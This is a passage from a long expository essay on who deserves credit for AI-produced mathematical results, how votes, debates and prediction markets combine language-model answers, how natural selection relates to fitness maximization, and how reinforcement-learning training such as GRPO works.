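Astra's 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), so the successful ones account for about 2% of the spending. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts (70%) on the five problems it solved. Including its 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 other problems lowers the success rate to about 7%.

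The repeated attempts also show which successes depended on luck. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so a report of a single success would have been a fair guide to its ability on those two. It solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, so the same report would have been misleading. These rates are rough because Epoch AI's extra attempts varied in budget and set-up.

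### How OpenAI chose its 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and computer science. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as a selection. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company didn't disclose how many.

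On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model to which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they are the results that the company judged significant enough to publish.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, but this isn't a success rate, because one family may cover several of the problems, OpenAI may have left out correct solutions it considered minor, and some of the published proofs may be wrong.

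Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, which on average used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions include two of the most prominent results, one on the Riemann zeta function and one on a case of the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. His caution seems justified, because OpenAI hasn't published the prompts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* notes that an independent advisory group of mathematicians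 had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts.

News reports disagree about whether that group checked the results. Engadget writes that the group confirmed them, while International Business Times reports that it hasn't endorsed them. The second account fits better with the group's own statement that publication is only the start of the process and that people need time to understand the work. ETV Bharat reported that statement in *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

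Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. Several results answer questions on Bloom's list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the list, counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's release.

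Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains about the ten August results. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whose ideas it uses. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results drew on recent work by other mathematicians without properly citing it.

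### When a model builds on other people's findings

Credit can be just as hard to assign when researchers give a model their own unpublished work. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme, and a research group replies that it had studied the enzyme for years and shared its findings with the model.

Both statements could be true, since the company claims only that its model helped. Credit depends mainly on how much of the discovery was already in the findings the group shared. The discovery belongs to the group if the model mostly restated those findings, but both contributed if the model drew a conclusion the group had missed. One test would be to ask the same model the same question without the group's findings, provided it hadn't seen them in training.

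### Credit for making a difference

That test is one way to assign credit, based on how much worse the outcome would have been without each contributor. If neither the expert advice nor AlphaEvolve could have produced the difference basis alone, both deserve credit by this standard, and a Shapley calculation would split it evenly.

The standard makes a model's credit depend on which other models exist. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a claim that two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, have since proved one of the August results in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, Astra mattered less to that result than the announcement suggested. But the other models may have had an easier task, because by then their users knew the problem could be solved. The Nikodym experiment showed how much that kind of information can help.

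If two models can each prove a theorem, removing only one of them doesn't change the result, so a simple version of the standard gives credit to neither. The same thing happens when two people make a discovery independently. The Shapley value avoids this by giving each half the credit.

This standard also gives credit to whoever posed the problem. Posing it can be the harder part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) are often much harder to discover than their proofs. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Tao warns that even a rumor about someone's research can now set off a massive AI effort on the same problem, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas secret.

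A model can earn this kind of credit without understanding anything. Gode and Sunder's random traders also made a difference, because an auction without bids produces no trades.

### Credit for understanding

A second standard credits whoever can explain why the result holds. AlphaEvolve's 50,000-step function for the second autocorrelation inequality is so irregular that it is hard to plot. A computer can verify the function's bound, but the function does little to explain why the bound holds.

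On another problem, Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which inequalities of a certain kind hold for all polynomials whose roots add up to zero. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would confirm this, but the results suggested that stronger inequalities were possible. The discovery depended on AlphaEvolve's search, but the researchers found the explanation themselves. When they examined the polynomials, they realized that they had overlooked a consequence of the roots adding up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

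A model that writes a proof has a better claim to understanding, because a proof contains reasons. Astra's solution to problem 74 shows that certain networks need at most three colors if no two linked points may share one. It removes a few links at a time until two colors are enough, then puts the links back while controlling where the third color appears. Adamczewski and Bloom can summarize that idea, but they say mathematicians haven't yet properly "digested" any of the five solutions. While studying Astra's disproof of problem 1, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

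A correct proof isn't enough to show that the model understood it, since a student can also write out valid steps without seeing why they work. A better test would be to ask the model which assumption the proof depends on most, or to have it adapt the argument to a related problem. These tests make sense for Astra, which worked on each problem for hours and produced a complete argument. They are harder to apply to the models inside AlphaEvolve, because each call is given only a few earlier programs and returns one more, and the final result may depend on hundreds of calls.

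## Votes, debates and markets among models

AlphaEvolve can combine hundreds of model calls because it uses a scorer to decide which programs to keep. Many questions have no scorer. For these, a system can combine answers by having several models vote, discuss the question first, or bet on the outcome.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

If 25 judges vote on whether a defendant is guilty, and each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. With 101 judges, it is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if judges are independent and equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows, approaching certainty. If the probability is below one half, a larger jury is less reliable. With 25 judges who are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about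 15% of the time.

The gain disappears if all the judges make the same errors, because the majority is then right 60% of the time, like any single judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even judges who don't talk to each other can make the same errors, because shared evidence, shared methods or even a hot courtroom can mislead many of them at once. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time in the 70% of cases that are clear, but only 25% of the time in the 30% that are misleading. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but a jury of 25 now reaches about 70% instead of 85%. A larger jury can't do better, because it is even more likely to be wrong in the misleading cases.

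The same reasoning applies to drawing many answers from one language model and returning the most common one. The samples for any given question are independent, but they come from the same model, so a question that misleads one sample tends to mislead the others. With enough samples, the vote returns the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer falls short of a majority. A right answer that appears in 40% of the samples wins if the rest are scattered over many wrong answers. But when the model's most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples only makes that answer more certain to win. This is why majority voting barely improved beyond 100 samples in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

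### How much models' errors overlap

Using different models should help if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards with 71 and 349 models. On the first, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even unrelated ones, perhaps because the questions they still miss have one especially tempting wrong answer.

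Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from a separate study, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

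Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a standard formula to convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. For N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Copies of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.70 on questions about common misconceptions, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies can't raise this above 1 divided by the correlation, which is also about 1.4. Four different small models had a correlation of 0.40. At that correlation, ten forecasters are worth 2.2 independent ones.

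Begin and colleagues trace much of the overlap in errors to preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so its copies may still do better as a group even though their errors are more similar.

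A majority vote can do worse than the best single model for reasons other than correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to correlation, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But an equal vote also lets weaker models outvote the best one. The paper also claims that the group "knows" the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, since on questions with four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about 99% of the time.

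### Debate or vote

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the system then takes a vote. If the result beats a single copy, the discussion or the vote could be responsible. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects by also counting the votes before any discussion.

They used five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. Debates lasted two, three or five rounds. Each copy saw all the other answers or only some of them, or a central agent combined the answers. The table shows average accuracy:

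| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst form of debate | 65.5% | 56.7% |

The vote alone gained 4.9 and 10.4 points over a single copy, and no form of debate matched it on average. Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and five rounds of full debate scored 67%. Without the arithmetic questions, Qwen's vote and its best debate both scored about 73%, while Llama's vote still led, 70% to 67%. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate added nothing to the vote than that it did harm.

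Choi and colleagues explain this by modeling an agent's belief as an urn of colored balls. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so the agent gives the right answer 60% of the time. The agent then reads the others' answers and adds a matching ball for each. If the others have similar beliefs, 60% of the new balls will be for the right answer on average, so the expected share stays at 60%. This makes the share a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. A particular debate can still drift either way, depending on the early answers. The agents also become more alike as they read each other's answers, so the final vote combines fewer independent opinions.

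The model assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than an equally common wrong one. To test the alternative, Choi and colleagues had agents keep any correct answer. Accuracy rose to 82.9% with five rounds of full debate, but this required knowing the correct answers, so it was much like repeated sampling with a perfect verifier. When they used the majority's answer in place of the correct one, the best result was 76.3%, just below the simple vote.

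Later papers mostly keep this model and change the assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate improves beliefs on average if agents state their confidence and are more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training models to criticize each other's answers has the same effect. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gained little from debate compared with voting, while the newer Qwen3-4B gained consistently. Debate also helped more when the first answers included a correct one that had lost the vote. In all these cases, improving on voting depends on the models' ability to recognize a better answer.

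Copies of one model may also have little new information to exchange. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate scored 84% on medical questions, compared with 82% for the vote.

### How a price combines forecasts

A vote counts all members equally, but forecasters can earn different weights because the outcome eventually shows how good each forecast was. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q and reports p, her expected score is:

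(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

A prediction market turns such a rule into a price. Traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price of a share serves as the group's probability. In one common design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, a program always offers to trade and adjusts the price after each purchase. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p receives these amounts, with negative amounts being losses:

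b × ln(p/p₀) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't

The constant b sets how much money it takes to move the price. If the price is 0.50 and a trader believes the probability is 0.80, her expected profit is highest when she moves the price to 0.80. With b at $100, she gains $47 if the event happens and loses $92 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain about $19 on average. The next trader starts from 0.80 and moves the price only if she disagrees.

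Over time, traders who have been right gain money and can move prices further. Suppose two forecasters have $100 each and give an event probabilities of 80% and 40%, so their pooled forecast is 60%. The event happens, and each forecaster's money is multiplied by her forecast divided by the pooled one. The first now has $133 and the second $67. If they make the same forecasts again, the pooled forecast is 67%. Someone who began by trusting both forecasters equally and updated by Bayes' rule would arrive at the same weights. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) proves this equivalence for a betting scheme in which forecasters reinvest their winnings. Nobody has to know in advance who is reliable, but the scheme needs outcomes to adjust the weights.

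### Language models as traders

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can pool private information by trading. Each market used the logarithmic rule and had three traders, each with part of the information needed to determine the outcome. In the easiest version, each trader knew one of three yes-or-no facts, all of which were "yes", and the share paid out if at least two were "yes". The first trader, knowing one "yes", should value the share at 0.75. The second can infer from that price that the first trader's fact is "yes" and, since its own is too, raise the price to 1.

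In the hardest version, each trader knew two of the facts, and the share paid out only if exactly two were "yes". All three were "yes" again, so the share was worthless. The first two traders should both leave the price at 0.50. The third can find the answer only by working out what the second would have inferred from the first one's trade if the facts had been different.

Across 1,772 markets with eight smaller or older models, the median price of the correct outcome was close to 1 in the two easiest versions, 0.73 in the third and 0.50 in the hardest. In economic theory, fully rational traders would reach the right price in all four. The trading rule never changed, so the failures came from the traders' reasoning. When Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, these models did better in the three easiest versions but not in the hardest,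 where they tended to stay near 0.50 instead of being confidently wrong. This market needs traders who can interpret a price, whereas Gode and Sunder's auction was efficient even with random bids.

Adding traders to a market doesn't help if they all have the same information. Begin and colleagues' markets of 5 to 40 Llama copies were right between 66% and 70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy.

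### Pooled forecasts

A better rule for combining forecasts can still improve the result with the same models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He fitted a weight for each model on 160 older questions, then tested the combination on 94 questions that were settled after all the models' training data ended. The weighted combination beat every individual model and all the simple averages, and a neural network did about as well as the weighted combination. The extra accuracy came from past outcomes and from differences between the models' errors. The models were still well behind the human traders, even when Douven compared each model with the market price on the date its training data ended.

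How the models' forecasts are weighted seems to matter more than how many models are combined. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of weaker models with the strongest single model in 16 groups of forecasters. In 11 groups, at least one pair with fitted weights matched or beat the strongest model, but adding more models didn't consistently help. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so some pairs may have done well by chance. The strongest model may also have done well by chance, because Peng and colleagues identified it by its score on the test questions.

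In *ForecastGym* (2026), a simple average of four models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.224 (lower is better), about the same as the best single model's 0.222 and worse than the market price's 0.199. Mixing the price into the models' forecast improved it, but no mixture beat the price alone. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a mixture with about a third of the weight on the system's own forecasts beat both those forecasts and the price on heavily traded markets. *AIA Forecaster* fitted the weights to past outcomes, while *ForecastGym* used fixed weights.

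*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament to predict which new ventures would succeed. Every pool of models, people or both did worse than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone choosing a forecaster beforehand wouldn't have known which model would do best, so a pool could still have been the safer choice.

Most of the accuracy in these experiments came from the models. The combining rule added accuracy mainly when the models made different errors and past outcomes were available for setting the weights.

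### Answers that no member gives

A vote can return only an answer that some member proposed, so the factor-of-n limit applies to votes as well. A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. If every model gives an event a 30% chance, the average is 30%, even if each has a different piece of evidence that the event will happen. The traders in Galanis's easier markets could go beyond their starting beliefs, but only because they worked out from the price what the others knew.

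A group can be right even if none of its members has the right answer. Suppose a patient meets all three conditions required for a diagnosis, and three models check her records. Each model wrongly rejects a different condition, so each would rule out the diagnosis on its own. But every condition still passes by two votes to one, so a program that takes a vote on each condition and then applies the diagnostic rule gives the correct diagnosis. Similarly, voting on preferences can give a group inconsistent preferences even if each member's are consistent.

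## Adaptation in biology without an optimizing organism

In the medical example, none of the models reached the right diagnosis, but someone had written the diagnostic rule into the program that counted their votes. Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and immune systems without any such rule or any description of a good eye.

### Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction

Suppose some animals blink slightly faster than others when something flies at their eyes. The faster blinkers lose fewer eyes to thorns and grit, so on average they live longer and raise more young, which inherit the faster reflex. After enough generations, almost every animal has it. If a mutation then makes one animal faster still, the process repeats, so small improvements accumulate as they do in an evolutionary search over programs.

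*Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths, 1999) defines an adaptation as a trait that exists because natural selection favored it, and the blink reflex is one of its examples. The reflex is an adaptation "for" protecting the eye because it spread by protecting the eye. This explanation requires only that the animals differed, that their offspring resembled them, and that the differences affected how many offspring they had. The word "for" describes the trait's history, so it applies just as well to animals that understand nothing about eyes.

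AlphaEvolve needed a person to write its scorer. In nature, the number of surviving offspring takes the scorer's place, and nobody has to calculate it.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who later took up evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 that covers all such cases:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains each term. The left-hand side is the change in the average of a trait, z, from parents to offspring. A parent's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the population average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. This term defines selection. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E averages these differences, giving more weight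 to parents with more offspring. Gardner calls this part transmission.

Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, while the other half are 20 cm tall and leave three. Their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, and the covariance between relative fitness and height is 2.5 cm. If the offspring of tall plants are 2 cm shorter than their parents and the offspring of short plants are the same height as theirs, the transmission term is −1.5 cm. Average height therefore rises by 1 cm, from 15 to 16 cm.

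Price also showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a line fitted to fitness against the trait. Selection on a trait therefore stops if all individuals have the same value of it or if it has no overall association with fitness. The association doesn't have to be causal. If tall plants happen to resist a fungus, average height can rise even though height itself is useless.

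Critics have compared the equation to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner agrees that it predicts nothing by itself, since it follows from the definitions of its terms. But he argues that it defines what selection is, much as the footballer's remark would explain winning to a child who didn't know how games are won. The equation describes only one generation of parents and their offspring, and has no term for a state the population is heading towards.

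### Four claims about maximization

Ecology textbooks often assume that selection maximizes fitness, while most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify this assumption. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates four claims that go by that name:

| | At a stable equilibrium | While the population is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | It is at a maximum | Selection pushes it up |
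| Individual organisms | Each has the fittest feasible form | Selection pushes the population towards that state |

Both claims about average fitness hold in some simple models, where one gene affects survival, mating is random, and the fitness of each type doesn't depend on how common it is. They can fail when several genes interact. A gene that helps a parent may harm the offspring, because sexual reproduction combines it with different genes. In 1964, Patrick Moran built a two-gene model in which average fitness falls over time and settles far from any maximum.

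### Fisher's theorem and a prisoner's dilemma

In 1930, R. A. Fisher announced a "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which for decades most biologists took to mean that average fitness never falls. For separate generations, it has this form:

partial change in average fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / average fitness

The additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in fitness that we can explain by giving each version of a gene a fixed average effect and adding up these effects. A variance is never negative, so the partial change can't be negative either. Price (1972) interpreted "partial" by dividing the change in average fitness into an effect of natural selection and an effect of environmental change, and took the theorem to cover only the first. Fisher counted a great deal as environment, including the other genes in the population.

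A prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Animals meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 offspring each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets none. Offspring copy their single parent's behavior. When 90% of the population cooperates, cooperators average 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6, so the overall average is 2.89.

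The next generation has only 84% cooperators. If cooperators still averaged 2.7 and defectors 4.6, the shift towards defectors would raise the overall average to 3.00. That increase of 0.11 is Fisher's partial change, and it equals the variance in fitness, 0.325, divided by 2.89. But both types now meet more defectors, and their averages fall to 2.5 and 4.4. This lowers the overall average by 0.19, to 2.82. Defectors always do better than cooperators, so the decline continues. After eight generations, fewer than 1% of the animals cooperate, and the average ends up at 1, the lowest possible in this game.

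Birch argues that we shouldn't call the 0.11 the effect of natural selection, because selection also caused the loss of 0.19 by making defectors more common. The philosopher Samir Okasha had suggested calling the 0.11 the effect that selection would have in a constant environment. Birch replies that this description is empty in a case like this one, because selection can't change the mix of animals without also changing the opponents they face.

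In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen defends the partial change as a sound intuition that Fisher explained badly. Fisher didn't expect fitness to keep rising. According to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen 2020), he placed the theorem in a larger model with terms for a deteriorating environment and for crowding. The theorem is sound, but Birch's objection rules out using it to show that selection drives populations towards higher average fitness.

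### Grafen's maximizing organisms

In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (2008), Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, considers examples of falling average fitness irrelevant to what field biologists mean when they say that a bird's wing maximizes fitness. They are talking about the forms available to one bird, whereas average fitness describes a population and depends on the frequencies of its genes.

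His project, which he calls Formal Darwinism, connects two pieces of mathematics. One is the Price equation, which tracks gene frequencies. The other is an optimization program of the kind economists use for rational choice, which consists of a set of feasible options and a quantity to maximize:

maximize f(φ), for φ in Φ

Here Φ is the set of forms or behaviors that an organism could have, and f(φ) is how well it would do with each. To connect the two, Grafen defines two conditions. There is no scope for selection if no gene, real or hypothetical, would change in frequency. There is no potential for selection if no feasible alternative would spread when introduced. He then proves four links:

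- If every organism is optimal, there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
- If all organisms are equally far from optimal, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential.
- If some do better than others, there is scope for selection, and each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with success.
- If there is neither scope nor potential for selection, every organism is optimal.

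The proofs assume that there are no mutations, that a parent's two copies of a gene are equally likely to be passed on, and that all organisms face the same problem. The first versions also left out social behavior. When Grafen added it in 2006, the quantity to maximize became inclusive fitness. This counts the offspring an organism produces without help, plus the extra offspring others produce because of its help, weighted by how closely the organism is related to those it helps. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more increases its inclusive fitness by 0.5 × 3 − 1, or half an offspring.

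Birch's main objection is that the absence of scope and potential for selection isn't the same as a stable equilibrium. Suppose the fittest animals carry two different versions of a gene, A and B, and everyone in the population has one of each. All of them are optimal, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection. Yet under random mating, half of their offspring will have two copies of the same version and be less fit. A population can also be at a stable equilibrium when some of its members are not optimal. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria and two copies cause severe anemia, so where malaria is common, the gene can settle at a stable frequency even though some people are born with two copies or none and are less fit.

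A mutation might eventually provide the protection without the disease. Peter Hammerstein has compared evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops like this one before reaching a final stop where organisms are doing the best they can. Birch thinks that whether a population gets there depends on how long its environment stays the same and which mutations occur. Grafen can't use this defense because his proofs leave out mutation.

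The links also don't show that a changing population is getting closer to anything. In a biological version of rock-paper-scissors, each type spreads by outcompeting one rival, then declines as another outcompetes it, without lasting improvement. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, doubts that anything closely related to fitness is maximized when success depends on how common each type is.

*Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2014) points out that the links between selection and optimality would hold even if genetic constraints nearly always kept organisms from being well designed. Grafen treats such constraints as exceptions, but the gene interactions that produce them are common. The success of research that assumes maximization might show that the exceptions rarely matter, but then that success justifies the assumption, and the links add nothing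 to the justification. Okasha and Paternotte suggest using the links instead as axioms that any good definition of fitness should satisfy.

Grafen has conceded part of this. In 2008, he wrote that the links don't state when, or even whether, we should expect organisms to be optimal. In *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), his reply to a set of commentaries, he admits to some overselling and welcomes the suggestion about axioms, but rejects every charge of serious technical error. He leaves open whether an optimization program is the right way to represent design. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019), Levin and Grafen accept that other quantities predict gene frequencies in a wider range of models than inclusive fitness does, but defend it as a practical framework that social biology could hardly do without.

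One way to keep the idea of a maximizing organism is to treat the rest of the population as part of its environment. Once all the animals in the prisoner's dilemma defect, an animal that switched to cooperating would have no offspring instead of one. Each animal is then doing the best it can against the others, even though the average number of offspring is as low as possible.

### Whether the agent is the organism or selection

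An organism can therefore look like a sensible agent even when the process that produced it doesn't. Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) builds on this difference. Biologists often describe a cactus as if it had the goal of surviving and had grown spines as a strategy against animals that eat it. They also describe selection itself as an agent. Veit's *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021) describes the popular image of "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks that describing organisms as agents is well founded in many cases, but that describing selection as an agent often goes too far and causes confusion.

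Okasha thinks it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they all contribute to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. A cactus can meet this condition without having a mind. Some flowering plants fail it in one respect, because genes in their mitochondria make them unable to produce pollen. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds, not pollen, so sterile male parts can benefit these genes while harming the plant. Okasha would say that male sterility is a goal of the genes, not the plant. Because the interests of a group's members usually conflict, he accepts a group as an agent only when it resembles a single organism, as some insect colonies do.

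Treating selection as an agent would require evidence that the process itself reliably moves towards something. Simple one-gene models, where average fitness rises to a maximum, come close. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome of selection would be a very bad choice for a "mother nature" trying to maximize offspring. Okasha finds no general theorem that would justify treating selection as an agent, and concludes that biologists have to study particular cases to show that selection produces good design.

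Wilson accepts the distinction but doubts that unity of purpose can settle which thing to call the agent, because unity comes in degrees. One could also describe the plant as tolerating its sterile male parts. He discusses fire ants in which workers with one version of a gene kill queens that lack it. A biologist can describe the gene as eliminating a rival, or just describe what the workers do. Gardner (2019) objects instead that Okasha asks how well the idea of agency describes organisms, when its value to a scientist lies in suggesting hypotheses to test.

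### Spandrels and the adaptationist reply

If the case for good design has to be made trait by trait, biologists need a way to tell which traits selection has shaped. In a 1979 paper on the "spandrels" of St Mark's in Venice, Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of skipping this step. The spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the church's domes. Putting a dome on arches automatically creates such spaces, but the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for the mosaics.

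*Adaptationism*, a chapter in a companion to the philosophy of biology, summarizes Gould and Lewontin's charge that biologists had come to rely far too heavily on selection to explain evolution. In their view, biologists saw organisms as patchworks of traits, each favored by selection as a solution to some problem. One of their counterexamples was the human chin, which results from the way two parts of the jaw grow and may never have been a separate target of selection. They also complained that when one story about a trait's purpose fails, biologists tend to invent another instead of considering that the trait may have no purpose.

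The best reply is to treat adaptationism as a method. In *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), Birch distinguishes the decision to study complex design from the claim that selection reliably produces optimal organisms. He doubts the claim because cumulative improvement depends on a stable environment, favorable genetics and limited interference from chance. But a biologist can ask what a trait is for without assuming that it is optimal, or even that it has a purpose. In *The purpose of adaptation* (2017), Gardner argues that such questions are valuable because they lead to testable predictions.

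The sex ratios of parasitic wasps are a good example. If a single mother lays her eggs in a host and her offspring mate only with each other, extra sons merely compete with their brothers. W. D. Hamilton predicted in 1967 that she should produce just enough sons to fertilize her daughters, and that the share of sons should rise towards half as more mothers lay eggs in the same place. Several species adjust their broods this way. This result is compatible with Gould and Lewontin's warning about just-so stories, because the stories they objected to seldom made such specific predictions.

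Birch also argues that if selection maximizes fitness only under restrictive conditions, then a trait close to optimal is evidence that those conditions held in the population's past. Biologists can use this evidence to form hypotheses about how the ancestors mated or how genes affected the trait, and then test them.

### Organisms as executors of adaptations

Even a trait that was optimal when it evolved may not be optimal now. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness. Past selection favored mechanisms that respond to particular cues because, in those environments, the response usually led to more offspring. The mechanisms keep responding to the same cues even when the response no longer leads to more offspring.

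A taste for sweet things helped our ancestors find ripe fruit and other sources of energy. People who inherited that taste also enjoy drinks with sweeteners that provide no energy, though a maximizer of fitness would have no use for the sweetness. Contraception similarly separates sex from reproduction, and people who use it don't usually lose interest in sex.

An organism that follows a cue and one that tries to maximize its fitness would do much the same things in their ancestral environment, so watching them there may not be enough to tell them apart. An experimenter has to change the environment so that following the cue no longer increases fitness. Biologists who describe organisms as if they were maximizing fitness can accept this, since the description is meant for conditions like those in which the traits evolved. It is a mistake to use the description to predict behavior in new conditions,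 or to conclude from it that the organism wants to maximize its fitness.

An executor of adaptations can still have goals and plan for them. People compare options and work for years to buy a house or finish a degree, so in humans, selection has produced an organism that does its own searching. But few people search for ways to have more descendants. A man who did would donate to sperm banks as often as they allowed, and hardly any men do.

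## How training moves search into the model

Training is an outer loop that runs before anyone uses the model. It produces the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. The trained model benefits from the trials made during training without repeating them, much as an animal benefits from natural selection over earlier generations.

In the first stage of training, a program gives the model pieces of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program calculates that direction, whereas evolution depends on useful mutations arising by chance. A later stage, reinforcement learning, is more like the search and selection loops around AI systems. The model writes several answers to a problem, an evaluator scores them, and the program changes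 the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose one of eight answers is right and scores 1, while the other seven score 0. The right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight are wrong, their scores are equal and give GRPO no training signal.

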